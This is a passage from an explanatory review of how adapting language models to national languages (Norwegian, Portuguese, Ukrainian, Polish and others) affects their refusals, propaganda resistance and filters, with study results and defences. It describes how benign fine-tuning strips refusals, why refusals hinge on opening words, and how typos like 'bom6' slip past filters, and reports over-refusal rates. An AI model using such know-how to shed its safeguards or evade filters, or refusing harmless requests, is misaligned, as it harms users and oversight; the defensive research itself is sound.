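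The Nordic model was no better at Norwegian than the original Llama. It answered 61.4% of multiple-choice questions about Norway correctly, compared with 62.4% for Llama. Native speakers rated the fluency of its Norwegian answers at 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for Llama. The Thai adaptation improved fluency in Thai from 1.0 to 3.0. Only 15 people rated answers across all six languages in the study, so the fluency scores are rough.

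The safety results have weaknesses too. All 750 prompts are variations on the same ten requests, so handling one request badly can add as many as 75 harmful answers to a model's total. The requests printed in the paper are in English, so the test provides little evidence about refusals in Swedish or Thai.

The models also differ in more than language. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either adaptation, and most national developers don't disclose their training data. If AI Sweden started from the pretrained Llama rather than the version Meta had trained to refuse, the Nordic model had no refusal training to lose. A high rate isn't unusual for a model of this size either. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, gave harmful answers to 73.6% of the same prompts. Researchers have to test the same model before and after language training to find out whether it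 weakens refusals.

### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had a Gemini model write 1,000 ordinary requests and answers in English, and checked by hand that none touched on a safety topic. Gemini then translated the examples into Danish, Greek, Irish, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Chinese and Tagalog. The researchers fine-tuned six small models on each language separately, for one pass through the examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing a model's original parameters and training a small number of added ones.

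Each fine-tuned model received 440 harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench test, first in English and then in the language it was fine-tuned for. Native speakers had corrected the translated prompts. The researchers translated the answers back into English and used another model to classify whether each one complied with the request. This table gives the share of harmful prompts that the three smallest models complied with, averaged over three training runs.

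| Model | Training language | English, before | English, after | Training language, before | Training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
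| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma's compliance more than doubled in every case shown here. It also rose sharply in both tests after training on Danish or Greek.

Qwen3 0.6B seemed to become safer after training on any language except Chinese. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect the training damaged the model more generally. After five passes through the training examples, compliance with harmful prompts often fell to zero, probably because the models could no longer give a useful answer to anything.

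Danish and Greek are in class 3 on the six-class scale of language resources, which makes them the best guide here to mid-resource European languages. Their results depended on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, training on either language weakened refusals in English but not in the training language. Smaller languages weren't generally the worst affected. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language tended to rise more for languages with more digital text, and in the other four models there was no significant relationship between the two. A tiny model may write Danish too badly to give a usable harmful answer, which would hide some of the damage to its refusals.

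### Why an English test can miss the damage

After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Testing it in English would have done little to reveal this. Training on English barely changed the English results, and training on the other languages generally made the model look safer in English.

Gemma 3 1B showed a similar gap when Hawkins and colleagues repeated the Portuguese training with gentler settings. Its compliance rose from 30.2% to 36.8% in English (about 29 more harmful answers out of 440) and from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese (about 109 more).

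A developer who saw only the English result could reasonably attribute it to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench prompts after one run and 82% after another. Compliance rose substantially in every run, so the loss of refusals was real, but a single run is a poor measure of its size. The Portuguese rise of nearly 25 points is much too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

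An English test can also show a loss of safety that doesn't occur in the new language. After Hindi training, Llama 3.2 1B complied with many more harmful prompts in English but fewer in Hindi. However, the nine-point fall in Hindi is no bigger than the spread Fraser and colleagues found, and with gentler settings Hindi compliance rose slightly, to 25.3%.

Hawkins and colleagues gave the models a short version of the MMLU exam and found no consistent relationship between changes in exam scores and changes in refusals. A Danish developer could see a model's exam score hold steady without knowing that the model had started answering harmful requests.

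Most of these models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. In a limited check with larger models, Llama 3.1 8B also became more compliant in English after training on English or Hindi. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant.

### Training on raw text

A model learns little Danish from a thousand translated examples, and a serious national model is trained on far more text. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open chat model, on 200 million tokens of raw text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. All five have less web text than Slovenian.

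On a safety test where higher scores are safer, the 7B model's average score fell 6%, from 0.851 to 0.797, and the 13B model's fell 10%, from 0.821 to 0.737. Their scores for chat and following instructions fell by about a third, so refusals held up better than much of what the models had learned in instruction tuning. The damage was also far milder than in Gemma 3 1B, even though the 7B and 13B models received much more training.

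But Yamaguchi and colleagues measured safety only in English. The Nepali version could have lost more of its refusals in Nepali, as Gemma did in Portuguese, and the test wouldn't have shown it. The test also didn't cover political behaviour. Other researchers have examined that by testing Ukrainian and Russian adaptations of one model on war propaganda.

### How harmless training could weaken refusals

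The simplest explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the new examples more likely. If those examples contain no refusals, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping its earlier refusals, and a change that improves its Danish may overwrite parameter values that those refusals depended on.

Fraser and colleagues tested this in English by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on the same questions with answers written either by people or by the model itself. Training on the model's own answers, which contained almost nothing new for it to learn, did much less damage than training on the human ones. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

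Refusals may also be fragile because they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), safety training mostly changes those opening words. A model almost always refuses after beginning with "I can't help with that", and it tends to continue a helpful answer once it has begun one. Harmless fine-tuning examples nearly all begin with a helpful answer, so they could make such openings more likely for harmful requests too, possibly with little change to the rest of the model. Newer research, such as *ShallowDefend* (2026), still treats this dependence on opening words as a known weakness of current models.

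This could explain cases where fine-tuning weakens refusals in only one language. Portuguese answers begin with different words from English ones, so training on Portuguese could make Portuguese refusals less likely without affecting English refusals that begin with "I can't help".

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mathematical explanation. It treats a model's parameters as coordinates in a space, so training moves the model from one point to another. Safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. In earlier research, removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

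At first sight this should make harmless training safe. If 1,000 directions out of a billion affect safety, a random step puts only about a millionth of its squared length into them. But training steps aren't random, and their direction changes as the model moves. Springer and colleagues show that training which starts out almost entirely clear of the sensitive directions can bend towards them. Early in training, the drift and the damage then grow at least in proportion to these quantities:

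$$
\text{drift}\propto \gamma t^2,\qquad \text{damage}\propto \lambda\,(\text{drift})^2\propto \lambda\gamma^2t^4
$$

Here *t* is the length of training, γ measures how strongly the path bends towards the sensitive directions, and λ measures how sharply safety falls when the model moves along them. If the damage grows as *t*⁴, training for twice as long causes 16 times as much damage. A developer could see almost no change for a while and then a rapid drop in refusals.

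The proof applies only when the path bends in this way. In experiments with two small models, Springer and colleagues measured how far each round of training moved the parameters in sensitive directions. When they updated all the parameters, the movement was generally larger for the datasets that did the most harm. With LoRA, the relationship was much less clear. Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, so this theory can't easily explain their results.

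Forgetting is the only one of the three explanations with much direct evidence from language adaptation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that freezing the parameters most important to a model's existing abilities largely preserved its refusals, though again only in English. This is what we would expect if forgetting were the cause. The evidence for the other two explanations, opening words and bending paths, comes mainly from English experiments.

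Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training on different languages moved the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In five of the six models, English training moved it furthest, yet often changed compliance least. Small movements went with more compliance in both Llama models and with more refusal in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The amount of internal change therefore doesn't indicate whether a model has become more dangerous, which complicates any simple account of forgetting.

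Models also differ before any fine-tuning. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared three models across eight languages. In Qwen and Gemma, the signals separating harmful from harmless requests were strongest in the late layers for every language, but in Llama this was true for only five. A method that protects the same layers in every language may therefore suit some models better than others.

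### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

The easiest remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which adding up to 5% safety examples was enough to maintain refusals, while larger amounts made models refuse harmless requests. The paper compares this approach with methods from continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones.

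One of these methods, dark experience replay (DER), also stores a small set of harmful requests, along with the scores that the original safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it penalises the new model for moving away from those scores. Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored safety examples. It keeps the model's internal response to each new training example close to the original model's.

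Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school maths problems, first with clean data and then with data containing 10% harmful examples.

| Method | Attack success, clean data | Maths score, clean data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | – | – | 5.8% | – |
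| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

DER prevented nearly all the damage to safety from fine-tuning on clean data, but it lowered maths scores by about three points. Its main drawback is that the model refused too many harmless requests that sound dangerous. With LwF, the model refused far fewer of these, but attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time when harmful examples made up 20% of the data. With another continual-learning method, which penalises changes to important parameters, attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time even when the data was clean.

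DER needed few safety examples. When the number was cut from 250 to 50, the attack success rate on the data containing harmful examples rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. If that also holds for language adaptation, native speakers could write enough Latvian or Slovenian examples in a few days. But Alssum and colleagues tested only maths, sentiment analysis and programming, and used older models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied their remedy during language training. They used 500 of the model's original training examples to find the parameters that mattered most to its existing abilities, then froze half of the parameters in most of the model. The 7B model's English safety score stayed at 0.850 instead of falling to 0.797, and the 13B model's fell to 0.805 instead of 0.737. The models learned the new languages about as well as with ordinary training, and the 7B model did slightly better. This is probably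 the most promising of these methods for a national developer, if tests in the new language confirm the result.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

Developers can also repair a model after adapting it. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that blends selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one. In tests on four models, this balanced safety and usefulness better than the other defences compared. Lemofouet and colleagues similarly report transplanting safety-related layers from a model trained in a high-resource language into one specialised in a low-resource language. The resulting model was safer on MultiJail and kept its performance on general tests.

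Safety training in the new language is the more direct approach. *IndoSafety* (2025) fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, the least safe model it tested, on safety examples in formal Indonesian. The model then gave fewer unsafe answers in every risk category and did only marginally worse on other tasks. It also became safer in Javanese and Sundanese, although the training included neither. This is encouraging for related languages, but Krasnodębska and colleagues found much weaker transfer between Latvian and Lithuanian.

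The Indonesian test included prompts about risks specific to the region, and SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers to between 25% and 45% of them. A European developer would also need both local and translated examples.

Training on poor safety examples can make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, attack success rates rose by up to 16.6 percentage points, because the models copied ambiguous answers that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped. Filtering out those answers reduced the problem.

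Even clear refusals can make a model's ordinary answers worse if they are the only safety examples in its training. That may be why the 70B Llama's Latvian writing got worse after Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal training. Alssum and colleagues' original safety training paired 5,000 harmful requests with 5,000 harmless ones that sounded dangerous, so the model learned when to help as well as when to refuse. Adding Latvian examples of both kinds might protect refusals with less damage to ordinary answers.

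## Ukrainian and Russian adaptations of one model tested on war propaganda

Training a model for a new language could change how it answers political questions as well as what it refuses. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, June 2026) looked for such changes in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and three adaptations of it, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. When asked in Russian, one of the Ukrainian adaptations gave far more credit to Russian claims about the war than the Russian adaptation did.

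### The three adaptations

About 15 Ukrainian researchers made Lapa as volunteers. They continued pretraining Gemma on about 35 billion tokens of text and then trained it to chat, as project leader Yuriy Paniv explained in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. Lviv Polytechnic, one of the universities involved, expects Lapa to become a base for Ukrainian state services, education and media systems.

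MamayLM is also for Ukrainian, but it comes from INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that coordinated the release with Ukraine's digital ministry. INSAIT's *MamayLM v1.0* describes training on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English text.

Saiga, the Russian adaptation, belongs to a collection of the same name. The collection contains Russian versions of various open models, and a single developer publishes it under the name IlyaGusev.

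### Dividing 100% between two positions

Kamińska and Klynina chose ten disputed narratives about Ukraine's history, government, territory, language policy and wartime atrocities. For each one, the model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised account (Position A) and the Russian one (Position B). One narrative is the Kremlin's claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime in need of "denazification". Here, giving Position A 95% is a firm rejection of the claim, while giving it 30% means rating the Russian account more than twice as likely.

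The researchers used two formats. In the structured format, the model had to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments for each position before giving its percentages. It was told not to equalize the number of arguments if the evidence was lopsided. In the conversational format, it wrote about three sentences on each position and then gave percentages, so this format was not fully open-ended either.

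The audit produced 240 scores, covering four models, ten narratives, three languages and two formats. The researchers asked each question five times, but they had set the models to choose the most probable next token, and the percentages never changed. The repeats therefore add little to the evidence from ten narratives.

### Lapa's low scores

The first column of figures gives each model's average for Position A in the structured Russian test. The other columns show how many points per question that model was above or below the average of all four models.

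| Model | Position A, Russian, structured | English, structured | Ukrainian, structured | Russian, structured | Russian, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saiga | 78% | +5.5 | +7.0 | +9.0 | – |
| MamayLM | 77.5% | – | – | +8.5 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 70% | – | – | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| Lapa | 50.5% | −9.5 | −12.0 | −18.5 | – |

In the structured Russian test, Lapa favoured the Russian position on six of the ten narratives. It gave Position A 30% on the "Nazi regime" claim, compared with Saiga's 95%, and 30% on the claim that the United States organised Ukraine's 2013–14 Euromaidan protests as a coup. Lapa had the lowest overall scores in every language and both formats.

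The models were much more reliable on some facts. Lapa never gave Position A less than 60% on the killings in Bucha, and all four models gave it exactly 75% on Russia's annexation of Crimea. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large amount of forensic and legal documentation on these subjects. But two of the models also gave word-for-word identical answers about Crimea, which is odd for models with different training, so it is worth checking for a recording error.

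The results also depended on the test format. In Russian, MamayLM was well above average in the structured test but about average in conversation, while Gemma rose relative to the average in conversation. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave Position A 35% in the structured test and 75% in conversation.

Kamińska and Klynina conclude that asking in Russian weakens Lapa's resistance and strengthens Saiga's. Their figures support the conclusion about Lapa, but the apparent change in Saiga comes mostly from their method. They compared each model with the average of all four, so when Lapa's scores fall, the other models look better. In the structured test, Saiga's lead over the average of Gemma and MamayLM was 3.5 points in English, 4.5 in Ukrainian and 4.3 in Russian. Lapa's shortfall against the same average grew from 11.5 points in English to 14.5 in Ukrainian and 23.3 in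 Russian.

A test in English would therefore have shown only about half of Lapa's problem in Russian. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* describes a study that tested 27 open models only in English.

### What the developers did about propaganda

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that the difference comes from the training text. They presume that Lapa's developers used mainly literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's data probably included Russian political journalism, historical scholarship and rebuttals of propaganda. They also suspect that Lapa had little further training in Russian and so relied on what Gemma had learned from Russian websites.

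Paniv's account contradicts the guess about Lapa. Protection from Russian propaganda was at the top of the team's priorities. The team started with pairs of claims and rebuttals from VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, and had other models write more. It used these pairs to build a classifier that removed suspected propaganda from the pretraining text. It also trained Lapa on the factual answers. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* includes an "antipropaganda" dataset with about 5,130 entries.

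Lapa LLM reports on the model page for *lapa-v0.1.3-instruct* that the filtering was effective in tests on propaganda and disinformation, but gives no scores. Those tests may have used Ukrainian questions, or ordinary answers rather than percentages. The page also lists "alignment fixes" since the previous version, so the results could depend on the version tested.

If the anti-propaganda examples were all in Ukrainian, Lapa may have learned to rebut these claims in Ukrainian but not in Russian. That would help explain why it did worst in Russian, but not why it also came last in Ukrainian.

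INSAIT does not report training MamayLM to resist propaganda or testing it for safety or propaganda. It trained the model on Ukrainian news and Wikipedia, and on questions and answers about Ukrainian history and culture written by a larger model. Yet MamayLM scored 27 points higher than Lapa in the structured Russian test and almost matched Saiga. The paper calls its surprising result a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but only one of the two Ukrainian adaptations shows it.

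The guess about Saiga's training is also doubtful. SourcePulse's *rulm*, a summary of the developer's wider project, says GPT models generated the project's training conversations. If the Gemma version was trained on similar data, an American chatbot may have influenced its answers about the war more than Russian journalists did.

Saiga also had a different starting point, a version of Gemma whose refusals someone had already removed, according to Featherless' *IlyaGusev/saiga_gemma3_12b* (2025). The audit's comparison of Saiga with Gemma therefore can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the Russian training.

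### Other possible causes

Lapa may have become worse at following complicated instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that further training on raw text can cause this, although Lapa's developers did train it to chat afterwards. The structured prompt requires a model to weigh two sets of arguments and express its judgement in numbers, and even Gemma sometimes failed to do this. On the question of Ukrainian nationhood, Gemma listed seven arguments for Position A and six for Position B, wrote that the evidence for A was significantly stronger, and then gave A only 35%.

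If Lapa often made this mistake, its percentages would be a poor measure of its arguments. A model that assigned percentages at random would average about 50%, close to Lapa's 50.5%. But at least one of Lapa's low scores matches its written argument. On the "Nazi regime" question, Lapa presented the Russian claims as legitimate counterarguments, while Saiga, using much the same facts, called them propaganda.

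Lapa might also have followed the prompt too closely. The prompt asked for a neutral historian and presented a propaganda claim as one of two historical interpretations, so treating both as serious positions was a natural response, though the prompt also allowed a one-sided verdict.

Another possible cause is Lapa's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces called tokens. To make Lapa faster in Ukrainian, the team replaced 80,000 of Gemma's roughly 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones. If many of the discarded tokens were Russian, Lapa would have to process Russian in smaller and less familiar pieces. This could explain the extra drop in Russian but is unlikely to explain the shortfall in English.

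The researchers could test some of these explanations with little extra work. They could swap the labels A and B to see whether the percentages stay with the arguments rather than the labels, and have people grade the written answers without seeing the percentages. They could also ask for the same judgement in simpler words to see how much the structured format affects the results.

The small number of narratives is a weakness, but no single narrative produced the result. Without the "Nazi regime" question, Lapa would still trail Saiga by 23 points on average in the structured Russian test. A bigger problem is that each language has only one or two models, so a peculiarity of Lapa's training can look like a general effect of adapting a model to Ukrainian.

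Kamińska and Klynina left out the system prompt to see how the models behave without a developer's instructions. This doesn't remove what Google and the other developers trained into the models, because that is stored in the parameters. A ministry that used Lapa would probably write its own instructions, perhaps including how to handle Kremlin claims, so its chatbot might do better or worse than the model in the audit.

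A newer Estonian test avoids the percentages. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the Estonian Language Institute asked models about 14 Russian narratives in English, Estonian and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some contained false assumptions and some tried to draw out misinformation. A model judge then graded how well the answers countered the narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the test covered 60 models and 75 questions. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, but the judge was also a Claude model. Disinformation experts had validated its grading, which reduces the concern about favouritism but does not remove it.

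### Does a model adopt the views of the nation it serves?

A model trained on a nation's texts may not share that nation's outlook, although many people expect it to. dev.ua describes Lapa as a model taught with a focus on Ukrainian values and context, but Lapa's scores show that neither this focus nor a large amount of Ukrainian text guarantees resistance to Russian claims. Saiga's scores show that a model made for Russian speakers does not necessarily accept the Kremlin's account.

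One reason may be that an adapted model keeps most of what it learned before. Lapa's additional training text amounts to less than 1% of what Google used to train Gemma. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama-2's answers about China with very little text, but that text repeatedly supported one side. Most Ukrainian web pages aren't about events like Euromaidan, so a model can learn to write good Ukrainian from them without learning how to answer claims about those events.

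MamayLM did well, so these results don't show that national training backfires. Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar have chosen the same base for a national model, according to razomua.media's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM*. Ukraine will need to test that model directly.

Sharing a nation's outlook is also different from being accurate. In July 2026, Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reported that a chatbot based in Ukraine had described Russia as having the advantage in the war, while four others called it a stalemate. An answer that is unwelcome in Kyiv may still be a fair reading of the evidence. The audit's percentages record how a model weighs ten chosen disputes, so they don't measure its general accuracy either.

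The scores also do not show how often a model would refuse a harmful request. Saiga started from a model without refusals and still gave the Russian claims the least credit in the structured Russian test. A model can evidently recognise propaganda without being trained to refuse requests, and it might still write propaganda when asked.

### How the language of a question changes answers about the war

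Commercial chatbots also give different answers about the war in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages on ten pairs of statements, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian in each pair. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each language, without a system prompt, which produced 67,200 scores.

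Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The resulting score ranges from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but the size of the lean varied widely. Countries tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies when the models' answers in their official languages were more pro-Ukrainian (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). People in those countries also tended to view Russia less favourably.

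Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging enters the training text. This is plausible because DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl. But Chupilkin didn't trace any answer to its source, and checked the translations only with automatic tools.

Weak comprehension could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a model's balance would be −70 if it understood every statement. If it misread 30% of them and rated its agreement with those at 50 out of 100, the balance would shrink to −49, and the model would look more favourable to Russia only because of the misreadings. This could well affect results in Sango, which has very little text, but not in Russian or Mandarin.

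After Ukrainian, the languages that drew the most pro-Ukrainian answers were Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian and Polish. There is less text in the Baltic languages than in Russian, but this didn't make the answers more favourable to Russia. A Russian speaker in the Estonian border city of Narva would probably get an answer that favours Ukraine in both Estonian and Russian, though a less firm one in Russian.

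## National models in Poland, Estonia and Latvia

Lapa and MamayLM are both Ukrainian adaptations of the same model, but they handled Russian claims very differently, so each national model needs its own tests. Poland, Estonia and Latvia all have open models with detailed documentation. Outsiders can download and test them, which they can't do with the localised ChatGPT in Estonian schools.

Six Polish research institutions built the PLLuM family of models, described in *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025). Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapt Llama and the Swiss model Apertus to Estonian in *EstLLM*. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) at the Latvian language-technology company Tilde present a model trained from scratch.

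| | PLLuM (Poland) | EstLLM (Estonia) | TildeOpen (Latvia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama, Mistral and Mixtral | Llama and Apertus | None |
| Parameters | 8 to 70 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
| Local safety work | Polish preference data and an output filter | None | Removal of propaganda from the training text |
| Refusals tested | Yes, in Polish | No | No |
| Honesty tested | Factual accuracy | Resistance to common misconceptions | No |

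### How PLLuM's developers made their training data

PLLuM's developers started from pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Mixtral. They continued pretraining on text from a new Polish collection of about 140 billion tokens, then released each model in two further versions. The instruct version had only instruction tuning, while the chat version also had preference training.

The instruction data contain 77,574 examples. People wrote or adapted nearly half of them, including more than 3,500 conversations that average 12 turns. Most of the rest come from existing Polish datasets, converted into requests and answers. The developers kept examples written by other language models to about 7%, partly because a model trained on such examples can pick up the other model's biases.

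For the preference data, 33 trained annotators wrote most of the prompts. These covered government services, disputed questions in Polish history and politics, stereotypes, and recent events that a model might invent details about. Open models then wrote the answers. The developers instructed some of these models to be biased, misleading or unhelpful, so that there would be bad answers to reject.

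Annotators usually ranked four answers from best to worst, and could write their own if all four were poor. Each ranking yields up to six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. By October 2024 there were 57,374 pairs from about 11,000 prompts. Only specially trained staff at the research institute NASK handled the harmful and controversial material.

The developers first tried translating English preference data into Polish, but only about 5% of the machine-translated examples passed human checks. They later compared models trained on English data, Polish data or a mixture, and chose to use only Polish data because it gave the best results overall. Kocoń and colleagues describe the other models as competitive on safety. The main faults of those models were unnatural Polish and answers that sometimes missed the cultural context.

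### PLLuM's safety results

The safety test had 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones, in the same 14 harm categories as RefusEU. The first column names the model each PLLuM version is based on. "Original" means that model as its developer released it for chat.

| Based on | Attack success, original | Attack success, PLLuM instruct | Attack success, PLLuM chat | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, PLLuM chat |
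|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 78.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.9% | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The instruct versions have high rates because they started from pretrained models without Meta's or Mistral's refusal training, and ordinary instruction tuning then taught them to help with almost anything. The high rates therefore don't show that the Polish training removed earlier refusal training.

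Preference training then cut the attack success rate to about 1%, but it also made the model somewhat less useful. The Mixtral-based chat model refused about 845 of the harmless prompts, while the original Mixtral refused 57.

The 1% figure may be too optimistic. The grader, Llama Guard, does not officially support Polish. Kocoń and colleagues credit the result to extensive training on adversarial prompts. If those prompts resembled the test prompts, the models could do worse against new kinds of attack.

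In a separate comparison, the gap between English and Polish depended heavily on the choice of prompts. On Do-Not-Answer, a widely used English test, the small Llama gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the prompts in English and 3.5% in Polish. On new prompts generated separately in each language, the rates were 0.3% in English and 24.3% in Polish. The new Polish prompts included slang, dialect and typing errors. A developer who relied on the older test would have missed most of the problem, perhaps because its prompts were already in Llama's training data. But Mistral Nemo did slightly better in Polish than in English on the new prompts, so not every model has this gap.

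To assess honesty, a model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate as a good reference answer. The small Llama's answers met this standard 61% of the time, and those of the PLLuM version based on it 72%. Bielik, a separate Polish model, reached 88%, well ahead of every PLLuM model tested. The judge's ratings matched those of human graders on factual accuracy only 78% of the time, so small differences mean little. The table also leaves out PLLuM's instruct versions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from preference training.

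The tests did not measure political balance. The judge was instructed to rate an answer as worse on safety if it contained speech on political ideologies or other divisive subjects. A model could therefore earn a good safety score by avoiding Polish politics, which would not help a voter who wanted a fair account of two parties.

### PLLuM's output filter

PLLuM's developers also built a filter called Guard, which checks both users' requests and the model's answers. It combines lists of banned expressions with three small classifiers that detect harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. Another component replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders.

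If an answer breaks a rule, Guard can send it back to the model to be rewritten and then check the new version. This doesn't work when the user sees the answer as the model writes it, because part of it may already be on the screen. In that case, Guard stops the answer and shows a refusal instead.

An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, and Guard judged 94% of them correctly. Its aggression classifier was the weakest part. Only 64% of the texts it flagged were aggressive, and it missed about a third of the aggressive ones. Guard also had no classifier for political persuasion or medical misinformation, although developers can add them.

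### An assistant for Polish public services

Kocoń and colleagues built a prototype assistant to answer citizens' questions about administrative matters. It searches 8,880 passages from official government websites and passes the five most relevant to the 70-billion-parameter PLLuM model. The model has to answer from those passages alone, cite them, and indicate when they don't contain the answer.

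The last requirement is a form of honesty training. The developers made about 96,000 training examples, each with a question, some passages and an answer. In 5% of the examples, they left out the passage the question was based on, so the model would learn not to guess.

In tests of this system's search, a relevant passage was among the top five results about 95% of the time. Another test used fixed rules to check the system's answers to 100 questions. For example, when asked how two sisters should split a funeral allowance after spending 4,000 and 1,000 złoty on the funeral, the system had to include the amounts 3,200 and 800 in its answer.

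| Model | Score on the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |
| PLLuM 70B | 89.7% |
| PLLuM 8B | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% |

The improvement on the small Llama is large. On a second set of 110 questions, graded by a model judge, the 70B PLLuM scored 87.6%, below Llama 3.1 70B at 90.3%. The second test also helped identify experimental versions that had learned the quirks of the first test or wrongly claimed the passages didn't contain the answer.

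None of these tests shows how the assistant would respond to a dangerous request. The rule-based test has a "safety" score, but it measures only whether the assistant declines unanswerable or irrelevant questions and avoids offensive language. The pattern of scores suggests that just two of the 100 questions tested for offensive language.

The PLLuM models in the table are also the instruct versions, which had no preference training. In the separate safety test, the 70B instruct version gave harmful answers to 71% of harmful prompts. A ministry would be wise to choose the chat version or put Guard in front of the model, and then test the complete assistant with harmful requests before opening it to the public.

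### Detecting harmful Polish text

A filter like Guard is only as good as its classifiers. Two Polish teams have built classifiers that anyone can download. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) present the first in *PL-Guard*. (Krasnodębska also led the RefusEU study.)

The researchers collected more than 7,000 Polish prompts and answers written by language models. Llama Guard first labelled each text, and people then corrected the labels. Three annotators checked the first 100 texts independently and agreed closely. The researchers kept 900 texts for testing, 700 of them harmful, and used the rest for training.

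They also made an altered copy of the test set, with between 1 and 20 changes to each text, including missing accents, keyboard slips and swapped letters. A person trying to avoid a filter might write "bom6" instead of "bomb", and many ordinary users leave out Polish accents.

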